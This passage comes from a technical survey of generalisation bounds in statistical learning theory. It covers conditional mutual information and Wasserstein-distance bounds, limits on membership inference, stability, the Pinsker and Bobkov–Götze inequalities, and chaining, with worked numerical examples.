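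For the average of coin tosses, the information does not shrink as n grows. Anyone who knows all n + 1 tosses and the average of n of them can calculate the value of the missing toss. With 100 fair tosses, that value carries 0.69 nats of information, so the bound is 0.59, while the bound from I(S;W) is 0.12. Lu and colleagues prove that for a coin with heads probability p, the leave-one-out bound approaches √(h(p)/2) as n grows, while the true gap shrinks as 1/n. In their simulations, conditioning on one candidate at a time instead of all n + 1 makes the bound shrink again.

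Lu and colleagues place all these constructions in one family. They hold out m examples, divide the n + m candidates into k blocks of equal size, and select n/k training examples at random from each block. Particular choices of m and k give earlier bounds, though the two limits in the table require finitely many hypotheses and losses between 0 and 1.

| Blocks, k | Held-out examples, m | Resulting bound |
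|---|---|---|
| n | n | One coin, given its own pair |
| 1 | 1 | Leave-one-out |
| 1 | Growing without limit | Whole sample, I(S;W) |
| n | Growing without limit | Single example, I(W;Z_i) |

The best bound in the family is therefore at least as tight as each of these, but Lu and colleagues consider finding the best m and k intractable in general.

Only some of the ordering among these bounds is proven. The chain from predictions to losses to loss differences follows from data processing, and conditioning on one member of a pair is provably at least as good as conditioning on both. For larger blocks, the evidence that conditioning on a single example helps comes from worked cases, as does the evidence for a new bound that leaves one example out of each block. For the mean of normal data, with blocks of three, this leave-one-out bound was tighter than both the single-example bound and the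 bound conditioned on each pair. In a problem with only two hypotheses, it was the only CMI bound in the comparison that beat the single-example bound.

### Guessing who was in the training set

In membership inference, someone with access to a trained model tries to work out whether a given example was used to train it. In the supersample, this means guessing U_i from W and Z̃. A blind guess is right half the time. Whether a guess is right is a variable with values 0 and 1, so the decoupling lemma with parameter 1/2 shows that for any method of guessing,

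P(correct guess) ≤ ½ + √(½ I(W;U_i|Z̃)).

If the information is 0.01 nats, no attacker can be right more than 57% of the time, however much computing power they have.

A simple attack connects this limit to the generalisation gap. The attacker compares the losses on both members of the pair and names Z_{i,0} as the training example with probability (1 + ΔL_i)/2, which favours the member with the smaller loss. Averaged over pairs, the attacker succeeds with probability exactly ½ + ½ · (expected gap), so a gap of 0.1 gives a 55% success rate. The limit on correct guesses applies to this attack too, so the gap on each pair is at most √(2 I(W;U_i|Z̃)), which is the individual CMI bound again.

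A successful attack also gives a lower bound on the information. If an attacker guesses each coin correctly with probability 60%, each I(W;U_i|Z̃) is at least 0.02 nats, so the bound calculated from these quantities is at least 0.20. The true gap may be much smaller. For example, an algorithm could attach a list of its training examples to a model that ignores the list. The attacker would then always guess correctly, even if the gap were zero.

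Haghifam and colleagues consider the harder task of recovering all n coins at once. By Fano's inequality, the probability of success is at most (CMI + log 2)/(n log 2). With 1,000 pairs and a CMI of 0.1 nats per pair, this bound is 0.15. That is loose for a task at which blind guessing succeeds with probability 2^(−1000).

Differential privacy limits such attacks. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the algorithm's CMI is then at most ε²n/2, so the bound on the gap is ε.

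## Bounding the gap with the Wasserstein distance

The supersample keeps the dependence finite by treating the candidate examples as known. The Wasserstein distance can also keep it finite, without extra examples. Averaging n normal measurements gives an infinite I(S;W), but the averages of two independent samples are usually close together, and many losses hardly differ between nearby hypotheses.

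Bounds built on this idea need a distance ρ between hypotheses and a loss that is L-Lipschitz in the hypothesis, meaning that

|ℓ(w,z) − ℓ(w′,z)| ≤ L ρ(w,w′) for all hypotheses w and w′ and every example z.

For example, the absolute error |w − z| is 1-Lipschitz in w for the ordinary distance on the line, by the triangle inequality. The Lipschitz condition restricts only how the loss changes with the hypothesis, so the loss can be unbounded and the data can have heavy tails, as long as the averages exist.

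### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over all couplings. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem gives a second formula for it:

𝕎(P,Q) = the largest value of E_P f − E_Q f over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

One direction is easy to prove. If X and Y have laws P and Q under some coupling, then E f(X) − E f(Y) = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E ρ(X,Y). Minimising the right-hand side over couplings bounds the difference by 𝕎(P,Q). The harder direction is to show that some f brings the difference as close as we like to this bound.

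Together, the two formulas can bound a distance from above and below. Let P give 0 and 10 equal probability, and let Q give 1 and 9 equal probability. Moving the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 10 to 9 moves it an average of 1 unit, so the distance between P and Q is at most 1. The function f(x) = |x − 5| averages 5 under P and 4 under Q, so the distance is at least 1. It is therefore exactly 1, even though P and Q have the same mean.

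### The whole-sample bound

Let W̄ have the same law as W but be independent of S. Then E L_μ(W) = E L_S(W̄), so the expected gap is the average of L_S(W̄) − L_S(W). For a fixed sample s, the empirical risk L_s is an average of n functions that are L-Lipschitz in w, so it is L-Lipschitz too. By duality, replacing a hypothesis drawn from P(W|S = s) with one drawn from P_W changes the average of L_s by at most L times the distance between the two laws. Averaging over samples gives

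|expected gap| ≤ L · E 𝕎(P(W|S), P_W).

This bound appears in *An Information-Theoretic View of Generalization via Wasserstein Distance* (Wang, Diaz and colleagues, 2019). For a deterministic algorithm, P(W|S = s) puts all its mass on one hypothesis, so the only possible coupling pairs that hypothesis with a random draw from P_W. The expected Wasserstein distance is then the average distance between the outputs from two independent samples. For the mean of 100 standard normal examples, the difference between the two outputs is normal with variance 2/100, so the average distance is 0.113.

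Unlike the mutual information bound, this one has no factor of 1/√n, so it shrinks only if the output varies less as the sample grows. Suppose a deterministic algorithm returns each of 1,000 hypotheses equally often, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and any two hypotheses are at distance 1. Then L = 1, and two independent outputs differ with probability 0.999, so the bound is 0.999 for every n, whereas the mutual information bound was 0.019 with 10,000 examples.

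The factor of 1/√n in the information proof comes from the independence of the n losses. The transport proof lacks this factor because it uses only the Lipschitz condition, which is no stronger for an average of 10,000 losses than for one loss.

An example from Wang and colleagues illustrates that the bound can't be improved much under that condition alone. Their theorem allows any empirical risk that is Lipschitz in w, even if it isn't an average of separate losses. In the example, the empirical risk is the absolute difference between |w| and |Z̄|, where Z̄ is the average of n normally distributed examples whose true mean is far from zero. Gradient descent with tiny steps, started at random near zero, ends very close to either Z̄ or −Z̄. The training loss is then almost zero, while the loss on an independent sample is about the distance between two sample means, which averages 0.113 for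 n = 100 and variance 1. The Wasserstein distance is also about 0.113, so the bound is almost exact. Wang and colleagues use a simpler estimate of the Wasserstein distance, which gives 0.24.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that any law Q that does not depend on the data can replace P_W, but the bound then gains a factor of 2. The factor is needed because the average of L_μ(w) under Q may differ from its average under P_W, so the proof has to use the gap L_μ(w) − L_s(w), which is only 2L-Lipschitz. If Q puts all its mass on the zero vector and ρ is the Euclidean distance, the bound is 2L times the average length of W. Wang and colleagues use the same Q to suggest a training objective, the empirical risk plus a multiple of the length of W, which is a common way to discourage large parameters.

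### One example at a time

As with mutual information, splitting the gap into n terms before bounding it gives a better result. Write

expected gap = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(W̄,Z_i) − ℓ(W,Z_i)]

and fix Z_i = z. The i-th term now compares the average of the single function ℓ(·,z) under two laws, P_W and P(W|Z_i = z). By duality, the averages differ by at most L times the distance between these laws, and therefore

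|expected gap| ≤ (L/n) Σ E 𝕎(P(W|Z_i), P_W).

*An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (Zhang, Liu and Tao, 2018) proved a bound of this kind for a training example chosen at random, and named the average distance in it the algorithmic transport cost. The version above, with a separate distance for each position in the sample, comes from *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues, 2021).

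They also prove that the single-sample bound is never larger than the whole-sample bound. The law P(W|Z_i) is the average of P(W|S) over the other n − 1 examples. By duality, 𝕎(P(W|Z_i), P_W) is therefore the largest value, over 1-Lipschitz functions f, of

E[ E[f(W)|S] − E f(W̄) | Z_i ].

Here the same f must be used for all values of the other examples. Choosing the best f separately for each complete sample can only increase the result, and the inner difference then becomes 𝕎(P(W|S), P_W). So 𝕎(P(W|Z_i), P_W) is at most the average of 𝕎(P(W|S), P_W) given Z_i. Averaging over Z_i and then over i completes the proof.

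The single-sample bound can be smaller than the whole-sample bound by a factor of n. Suppose an algorithm estimates the mean of a standard normal variable by returning the first of 100 examples, and the loss is the absolute error. Two independent outputs are 1.128 apart on average, so the whole-sample bound is 1.128. The single-sample bound averages one term per example. The first term is 1.128 and the other 99 are zero, because the output W is independent of those examples, so the bound is 0.0113. The true gap is also exactly 0.0113, since the algorithm has no error on its first example and an average error of 1.128 on every other one. The mutual information bounds are infinite here, even for single examples.

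If the algorithm's output depends on the order of the examples, averaging the n conditional laws before measuring the distance can tighten the bound. Suppose there are two examples, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the algorithm returns Z_1 − Z_2. Conditioning on Z_1 = 1 raises the mean of the output by 1, and conditioning on Z_2 = 1 lowers it by 1. Each conditional law is at distance 1 from P_W, so the single-sample bound is L. But the average of the laws given Z_1 = 1 and given Z_2 = 1 is P_W, and the same is true for −1. The gap is therefore zero for every loss. *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures* (2022) states the bound in this averaged form and notes that it equals the single-sample bound when the algorithm ignores the order of the examples.

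### The mean of normal data with absolute loss

In the earlier example with squared error, the basic single-sample information bound was about seven times the true gap. Absolute error is 1-Lipschitz, so it allows a comparison with the Wasserstein bounds. Let the examples be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let W be the mean of n of them.

The error on a fresh example, W − Z, is normal with variance 1 + 1/n. On a training example, the variance of W − Z_i is 1 − 1/n, because W moves with Z_i. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s has an average absolute value of s√(2/π), so

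expected gap = √(2/π) (√(1 + 1/n) − √(1 − 1/n)),

which is 0.00798 for n = 100.

For the single-sample bound, fix Z_i = z. The output is then normal with mean z/n and variance (n − 1)/n², while P_W is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. (The published calculation has n + 1 in place of n − 1 in the first variance.) To couple the two laws, take one standard normal variable G and set

X = z/n + (√(n−1)/n) G and Y = G/√n.

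Both are increasing linear functions of G. On the line, a coupling that preserves order in this way is always the cheapest, so the distance is exactly E|X − Y|. The difference is

X − Y = z/n − cG, where c = (√n − √(n−1))/n.

For n = 100, c is 0.0005. If we also average over Z_i, X − Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n² + c². Its standard deviation is 0.010013, and multiplying this by √(2/π) gives a bound of 0.00799. A slightly looser estimate by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues gives 0.0090.

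The single-sample information bound is √(2σ²I(W;Z_i)), where I(W;Z_i) is 0.00503 nats, as before. For every fixed w, the loss |w − Z| is a 1-Lipschitz function of a standard normal variable, so it is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, and the bound is 0.10. The variance of the loss never exceeds 1, although Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues say that it grows without limit and that the loss is therefore not sub-Gaussian for all fixed w.

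| Quantity | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.00798 | 0.0000798 |
| Single-sample Wasserstein bound | 0.00799 | 0.0000798 |
| Single-sample information bound | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Whole-sample Wasserstein bound | 0.113 | 0.0113 |
| Whole-sample information bound | ∞ | ∞ |

The single-sample Wasserstein bound is nearly exact because Z_i moves the output in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Conditioning on Z_i = z shifts the output towards z by z/n on average. Unless z is very close to zero, almost all likely outputs lie on the same side of z, so the absolute error falls by nearly the full length of the shift.

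The result carries over to higher dimensions. In 250 dimensions, with Euclidean distance as the loss and n = 100, the gap and the bound from the same coupling are both 0.158 to three decimal places. The single-sample information bound is 1.59, and the whole-sample Wasserstein bound is 2.23.

### Replacing one training example

Constructing a coupling by hand requires knowing the laws involved, but training twice always produces one. Replace Z_i with a fresh draw from μ, and let W⁽ⁱ⁾ be the output on the changed sample, with the algorithm making the same random choices in both runs. Given Z_i = z, the original output has law P(W|Z_i = z). The new output W⁽ⁱ⁾ doesn't depend on Z_i, so its law is still P_W. The two outputs are therefore a coupling of the laws in the single-sample bound, and

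|expected gap| ≤ (L/n) Σ E ρ(W,W⁽ⁱ⁾).

So if an algorithm's output moves only slightly when one example is replaced, its expected gap is small. For the mean of 100 normal examples, replacing Z_i with a new example Z_i′ moves the output by |Z_i − Z_i′|/100, which averages 0.0113. This is about √2 times the single-sample distance because the new example adds its own randomness.

A penalty on large parameters can guarantee this kind of stability in any number of dimensions. Suppose the losses are convex and L-Lipschitz in w, and the algorithm minimises L_S(w) + (λ/2)|w|². Let δ be the distance between the minimisers w and w′ for the original and changed samples. Because of the penalty, moving a distance δ away from a minimiser raises the objective by at least λδ²/2. The original objective is therefore at least λδ²/2 higher at w′ than at w, and the changed objective is at least λδ²/2 higher at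 w than at w′. When these two differences are added, everything cancels except the losses on Z_i and its replacement, which together contribute at most 2Lδ/n. Hence λδ² ≤ 2Lδ/n, so δ is at most 2L/(λn), and the expected gap is at most 2L²/(λn). With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.002.

An algorithm that must choose between distant hypotheses is less stable. Suppose it returns +1 when the mean of 100 standard normal examples is positive and −1 otherwise, with absolute error as the loss. Replacing one example changes the output 4.5% of the time, each time by 2, so the average change is 0.090. The single-sample Wasserstein distance is 0.064, and the true generalisation gap is 0.055. All three shrink as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

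**Uniform stability** (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) is a stricter requirement. In one common form, an algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β if replacing any one example in any training sample changes the loss on any example z by at most β. For a randomised algorithm, the condition applies to the loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices. Since W⁽ⁱ⁾ is independent of Z_i, the expected gap is the average over i of E[ℓ(W⁽ⁱ⁾,Z_i) − ℓ(W,Z_i)], and each term is at most β.

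Uniform stability does not require a distance between hypotheses, but it must hold for the worst possible sample. The mean of normal data is not uniformly stable under absolute error for any finite β, because replacing one data point with an extreme value can move the mean arbitrarily far, although the average movement is only 0.0113. The penalised algorithm meets both requirements, with β = 2L²/(λn).

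Wang and colleagues credit Raginsky and co-authors with an earlier measure of stability, published in 2016 and based on the Wasserstein distance. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues recover the corresponding bound using the distance between P(W|S) and the law of the output when one example is unknown. They show with the triangle inequality that this distance is on average at most twice the whole-sample distance. With mutual information, by contrast, conditioning on all the other examples gives at least as much information per example as appears in the whole-sample bound.

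They also derive Wasserstein bounds for the supersample, again with an extra factor of 2. For the normal mean, the bound for individual pairs is (1/n) E|Z_i − Z_i′|, or 0.0113, which equals the average distance the sample mean moves when one example is replaced.

### Comparing the laws of the data

Dependence can also be measured in the other direction, by asking how far knowledge of the output shifts the law of the data. Fix W = w. The average loss on a fresh example is E ℓ(w,Z), and on the i-th training example it is E[ℓ(w,Z_i)|W = w]. Both are averages of the function ℓ(w,·), one under μ and the other under P(Z_i|W = w). If the loss is L-Lipschitz in z for every w, duality gives the backward bound

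|expected gap| ≤ (L/n) Σ E 𝕎(P(Z_i|W), μ).

In 2018, Lopez and Jog introduced a bound of this type that uses the law of the whole sample S given W. In the simplest case, where the distance between two samples is the sum of the distances between corresponding examples, their bound is L/n times the expected Wasserstein distance between P(S|W) and the law of S. The bound has the factor 1/n because each example affects only one of the n losses in the average. Any transport plan between whole samples also gives a plan for each example, so the bound above is never larger than theirs in this case. Lopez and Jog also allow Wasserstein distances of order p, which average the p-th power of the distance and then take the p-th root.

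The direction of the bound matters. In the normal-mean example, conditioning on W = w shifts the law of each training example by w and slightly reduces its variance. For n = 100, the average size of the shift and the backward bound are both about 0.08, ten times the true gap. The backward bound is this large because it includes the full length of the shift, even though most of the shift's effect on the error cancels. Shifting the examples to the right raises the absolute error for those above w and lowers it for those below.

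The backward bound is the better choice for the algorithm that returns the direction w of the mean of 100 points in the plane. The loss is minus the component of z along w. Changing w can change this loss by any amount if z is far enough from the origin, so no single L works for the forward bound. But w has length 1, so the loss is 1-Lipschitz in z. Conditioning on w shifts the mean of each training point by about 0.125 along w, and the backward bound and the true gap are both about 0.125.

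### Choosing a distance and estimating it

Multiplying ρ by a constant doesn't change the bound, because L falls by the same factor as 𝕎 rises. But changing how heavily ρ weights one parameter relative to another can change the bound a lot. For example, suppose a linear rule predicts y from w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, where x_1 can be as large as 1,000 and x_2 is at most 1, and the loss is the absolute error. Suppose also that the transport plan moves w_1 by 0.00001 and w_2 by 0.01. Under Euclidean distance, L is about 1,000 and the movement is about 0.01, so the bound is about 10. Under the distance 1,000|w_1 − w_1′| + |w_2 − w_2′|, L is 1 and the movement is 0.02, so the bound is 0.02.

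In principle, the best distance between w and w′ is the largest difference between their losses on any single example. The loss is then 1-Lipschitz, and no other distance gives a smaller bound. Two neural networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units are at distance zero, although their parameter vectors may be far apart. But calculating this distance requires a search over all possible examples.

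Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest choosing the distance to suit the loss. If the loss is a norm of the prediction error, the same norm is a natural distance between predictions. For 0–1 loss, they suggest setting the distance between any two distinct hypotheses to 1, which gives Alabdulmohsin's total variation bound. That bound can be tight even when the single-sample information is infinite, as it is for the threshold learner. With 10,000 examples, the bound for that learner is about 0.00014, compared with a true gap of about 0.0001.

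The ordinary distance between thresholds can't be used with the 0–1 loss of a threshold classifier, because the loss jumps between 0 and 1 when the threshold passes an input and so isn'tLipschitz. Squared error is not Lipschitz on the whole line, but it is Lipschitz with L = 2B if |w − z| never exceeds B. Cross-entropy is a Lipschitz function of the scores that a classifier assigns to the labels, even though it is unbounded. As a function of a deep network's weights, however, its Lipschitz constant depends on the inputs and on the other weights. For example, if a network multiplies an input of 1 by ten weights in turn, each equal to 2, a small change in the first weight changes the output by 512 times as much.

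Even with a suitable distance, 𝕎(P(W|Z_i), P_W) is hard to estimate when W has many dimensions. The obvious method is to train repeatedly, with and without Z_i held fixed, and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two collections of outputs. But two finite collections differ by chance even when they come from the same distribution. In d dimensions, with d above 2, this difference typically shrinks only as m^(−1/d) for collections of m outputs, so halving it in 100 dimensions would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many training runs. The average movement E ρ(W,W⁽ⁱ⁾) is much easier to estimate, by averaging the distance between outputs over pairs of training runs. It may be much larger than the Wasserstein distance, though, because the pairing that comes from replacing one example need not be the one that minimises the average distance.

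## How the KL and Wasserstein bounds are related

For the mean of 100 normal measurements under absolute error, the single-sample Wasserstein bound was 0.008 and the single-sample information bound was 0.10. The proof of the Wasserstein bound uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, and the proof of the information bound uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula. But under suitable conditions the information bound follows from the Wasserstein bound by one further inequality, most simply when geometry is ignored.

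### Ignoring the geometry

Put any two distinct hypotheses at distance 1. The Wasserstein distance is then the total variation, TV, and any loss between a and b is Lipschitz with L = b − a. The single-sample Wasserstein bound becomes

|expected gap| ≤ ((b − a)/n) Σ E TV(P(W|Z_i), P_W).

Pinsker's inequality converts total variation into KL divergence:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

To prove Pinsker's inequality, take any event A. The function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/2, by Hoeffding's lemma. The argument behind the decoupling lemma then gives P(A) − Q(A) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2). The total variation is the largest such difference over all events, so it satisfies the same bound. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) points out that Hoeffding's lemma and Pinsker's inequality with this constant are equivalent. For the two coins used earlier, the total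 variation is 0.25 and Pinsker's bound is 0.268, or 0.256 with the coins swapped.

Applying Pinsker's inequality to each term, and then moving the average over Z_i inside the square root, gives

((b − a)/n) Σ E TV(P(W|Z_i), P_W) ≤ ((b − a)/n) Σ √(I(W;Z_i)/2).

The right-hand side is the single-sample information bound with σ = (b − a)/2. So for bounded losses, the Wasserstein bound with this metric is never larger than the information bound, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues observe. Applying the same step to the whole-sample Wasserstein bound gives only (b − a)√(I(S;W)/2), without the factor 1/√n. The single-sample version recovers that factor because the terms I(W;Z_i) sum to at most I(S;W).

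Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 once the divergence exceeds 2 nats, although total variation never does. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality avoids this:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−D(P‖Q))).

For discrete laws P and Q with probabilities p and q, the sum of the smaller of p and q over all outcomes is 1 − TV, and the sum of the larger is 1 + TV. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds (Σ √(pq))² above by the product of these sums, 1 − TV². Jensen's inequality gives Σ √(pq) = E_P exp(½ log(q/p)) ≥ exp(−D(P‖Q)/2). Together, these bounds give TV² ≤ 1 − exp(−D(P‖Q)).

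| D(P‖Q) in nats | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 1.594 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.997 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 1 |

The crossover at 1.594 nats comes from *On f-Divergences* (2018). Using the smaller of the two bounds for each term keeps a few influential examples from making the overall bound useless. If an algorithm returns the first of its 100 examples and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the information bound is infinite, but the combined bound is 0.01.

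The improvement helps much less when many examples each have a small chance of being copied. The threshold learner returns the smallest training input labelled 1, so the divergence D(P(W|Z_i)‖P_W) is infinite whenever Z_i has label 1, which is half the time. With 10,000 examples, the combined bound is about 0.5, compared with 0.00014 for the total variation bound.

### The Bobkov–Götze theorem

With other metrics, whether KL divergence controls the Wasserstein distance depends on the reference law P. The Bobkov–Götze theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

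- every 1-Lipschitz function is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under P;
- 𝕎(Q,P) ≤ √(2σ² D(Q‖P)) for every law Q.

*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) derives the theorem from the two formulas behind the generalisation bounds. The Donsker–Varadhan formula can be turned round to read

log E_P e^F = the largest value of E_Q F − D(Q‖P) over all laws Q.

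Take F = λ(f − E_P f). The first condition then requires that

λ(E_Q f − E_P f) − λ²σ²/2 ≤ D(Q‖P)

for every law Q, every 1-Lipschitz f and every λ > 0. (Negative values of λ add nothing, because −f is also 1-Lipschitz.) By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the largest value of E_Q f − E_P f is 𝕎(Q,P). The largest value of λ𝕎 − λ²σ²/2 is 𝕎²/(2σ²). The first condition therefore says that 𝕎(Q,P)²/(2σ²) ≤ D(Q‖P), which is the second.

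Pinsker's inequality is the special case in which any two distinct points are at distance 1. The 1-Lipschitz functions are then those whose values differ by at most 1, so σ = 1/2 works for every P.

For a standard normal P, σ = 1. Let Q be normal with mean δ and variance 1. The log density ratio at x is δx − δ²/2, and its average under Q is δ²/2, so the right-hand side of the theorem is |δ|. The Wasserstein distance is also |δ|, because shifting all the mass by δ moves it a distance |δ|, and no plan can move it less on average when the means differ by that much. The two sides differ for other distributions. If Q is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 0.80 and the bound is 1.27.

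According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* (2015), a standard normal distribution satisfies the inequality with σ = 1 in any number of dimensions, even for the Wasserstein distance of order 2. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues extend the theorem to distributions with other tails by replacing the square root with the inverse conjugate ψ*⁻¹(D(Q‖P)).

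Sub-Gaussianity is therefore what connects the two families of bounds. If every 1-Lipschitz function of the output is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under P_W, then

(L/n) Σ E 𝕎(P(W|Z_i), P_W) ≤ (L/n) Σ √(2σ² I(W;Z_i)).

This σ measures how much the output varies from one sample to another, while the σ in the usual information bound measures how much the loss of a fixed hypothesis varies from one example to another. When the output is the mean of 100 normal measurements, its standard deviation is 0.1, so σ = 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.010. Most of the difference between 0.10 and 0.008 therefore came from the sub-Gaussian parameter, and very little from using KL divergence.

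The backward bound compares P(Z_i|W) with μ, so the sub-Gaussian parameter describes the examples, as in the usual assumption. If every 1-Lipschitz function of an example is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under μ, the backward bound is at most the information bound with parameter Lσ.

The theorem needs every 1-Lipschitz function to satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues draw the same conclusion by assuming only that the loss is Lipschitz and sub-Gaussian, but this assumption is not enough. Suppose the only training example Z is a fair bit, the algorithm returns W = 1000Z, and the loss is min(|w − z|, 1). This loss is 1-Lipschitz in the usual distance on the line, and it is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/2 because it lies between 0 and 1. The true gap is 0.25. The information bound is 0.59, but the Wasserstein bound with L = 1 is 500. If the distance between any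 two distinct hypotheses is instead set to 1, the Wasserstein bound falls to 0.5.

### When each bound is preferable

The inequality cannot be reversed. Two point masses a small distance δ apart have Wasserstein distance δ but infinite KL divergence, so no multiple of the Wasserstein distance can bound the divergence. For Zhang and colleagues, the main advantage of the Wasserstein distance is that it stays informative when two distributions hardly overlap.

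A Wasserstein bound suits a deterministic or nearly deterministic algorithm whose loss changes little between nearby hypotheses. An information bound is better when the loss has light tails but no useful Lipschitz constant. It may also be the only bound anyone can calculate, because KL divergence obeys a chain rule and has a simple formula for two normal distributions. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that researchers have used KL divergence to derive analytical bounds for specific algorithms.

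On a bounded set of hypotheses, 𝕎 is at most the diameter of the set times the total variation, so a bound on the total variation always gives a bound on 𝕎. The diameter depends on the metric. If a model has a million weights, each between −0.1 and 0.1, the diameter is 200 in Euclidean distance. It is only 0.2 if the distance between two models is the largest difference in any one weight, though the loss may then need a larger L.

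### Adding noise or rounding the output

Information bounds can take some account of geometry if they measure a blurred version of the output. One way to blur it is to add normal noise ξ with standard deviation τ in each coordinate. Two point masses at distance δ then become two overlapping normal laws, with divergence δ²/(2τ²). For general laws P and Q, one can pair their points by the cheapest coupling and average the divergences of the pairs. Since KL divergence is convex, this gives

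D(P with noise ‖ Q with noise) ≤ 𝕎₂(P,Q)²/(2τ²),

where 𝕎₂ is the Wasserstein distance of order 2. Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, include a proof.

The noise can be part of the algorithm itself. Xu and Raginsky suggest it as a way to control the information in empirical risk minimisation, at some cost in training loss. It can also exist only in the analysis. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, the noise changes the expected and empirical risks by at most L E|ξ| each, on average, so

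|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W+ξ)/n) + 2L E|ξ|.

When W is the mean of 100 standard normal measurements and the loss is absolute error, I(S;W) is infinite. If ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ = 0.04, I(S;W+ξ) is 0.99 nats. The mutual information term of the bound is then 0.141 and the noise term is 0.064, so the bound is 0.205.

Rounding works in a similar way. Let Ŵ be a compressed version of W, and let ε be an upper limit on how much the expected gap of W exceeds that of Ŵ. Then

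expected gap ≤ √(2σ² I(S;Ŵ)/n) + ε.

Coarser rounding lowers the information and raises the distortion ε. Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, studies the least information compatible with a given distortion. Rounding the mean of the 100 measurements to the nearest 0.1 leaves 1.46 nats of information. The average rounding error is 0.025, so ε = 0.05, and the bound is 0.22.

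*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) proves a version for conditional mutual information that applies a random projection before the rounding. In all such bounds, ε must be obtained without using the gap of W. If Ŵ is a constant, the information is zero and ε equals the gap, so the bound is exact but only restates the gap. A Lipschitz condition avoids this circularity because it limits the distortion without any knowledge of how W depends on S.

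In this example, both devices give looser bounds than the whole-sample Wasserstein bound of 0.113. They are more useful when the blurred output is much easier to analyse than the original.

### Chaining

Rounding requires choosing one resolution. Chaining, a method that goes back to Kolmogorov in the 1930s, uses a sequence of resolutions and exploits the fact that similar hypotheses have similar generalisation gaps. *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (Asadi, Abbe and Verdú, 2018) combines chaining with mutual information.

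Let g(w) be the gap of a fixed hypothesis w on the random sample. Define the distance between w and v as the largest difference between their losses on any example, divided by √n. By Hoeffding's lemma, g(w) − g(v) is sub-Gaussian with a parameter equal to this distance. The construction assumes that the hypothesis set is bounded in this distance, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the hypotheses into cells of radius at most 2^(−k), for each integer k from a scale as coarse as the whole set onwards. Each division refines the one before.
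2. Write [W]_k for the cell that contains W at level k, and let W_k be a representative of that cell within 2^(−k) of W.
3. Write g(W) as the gap of one fixed hypothesis plus the sum of the steps g(W_k) − g(W_{k−1}).

The fixed hypothesis has an expected gap of zero. In each step, W_k and W_{k−1} are at most 2^(−k) + 2^(−(k−1)) = 3·2^(−k) apart, which limits the sub-Gaussian parameter. Applying the information bound to each step separately gives

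expected gap ≤ 3√2 Σ_k 2^(−k) √I([W]_k;S).

As k grows, I([W]_k;S) approaches I(S;W), which may be infinite, but the sum can still be finite. For a deterministic algorithm with d parameters, halving the cell size typically adds about d log 2 nats, so I([W]_k;S) grows roughly in proportion to k while its weight in the sum halves at every step.

Asadi and colleagues use the earlier problem of choosing a direction in the plane as their example, with a single training point. The algorithm returns the direction of that point with probability p and a random direction otherwise. The classical chaining bound does not depend on the algorithm and uses the logarithm of the number of cells instead of the mutual information.

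| p | True gap | Information | Classical chaining | Chained information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | ∞ | 19.04 | 19.04 |
| 1/20 | 0.063 | ∞ | 19.04 | 1.10 |
| 1/100 | 0.0125 | ∞ | 19.04 | 0.24 |
| 1/400 | 0.0031 | ∞ | 19.04 | 0.061 |

The first row's chained value comes from *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*. The chained bound falls with p, as it should, but it remains 15 to 20 times the true gap. The backward Wasserstein bound is much closer to the true gap, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out. For p = 1/20, knowing the output changes the point's distribution only with probability 1/20. When it does, rotating the point about the origin to the output's direction moves it 1.60 on average, so the bound is at most 1.60/20 = 0.080.

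Chaining also works with other measures of dependence. *Chained Generalisation Bounds* (2022) gives a general recipe for this, but does not settle whether a chained bound is generally tighter than its unchained version. Chaining helps most when the output's distribution is very concentrated. *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2022) replaces the fixed cells with random approximations of the output, and shows in two examples that this overcomes some difficulties of the original chaining method.

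### Replacing mutual information with other convex measures

Lugosi and Neu show that any strongly convex measure of dependence gives a bound that shrinks as 1/√n, provided that the loss is small in a matching norm.

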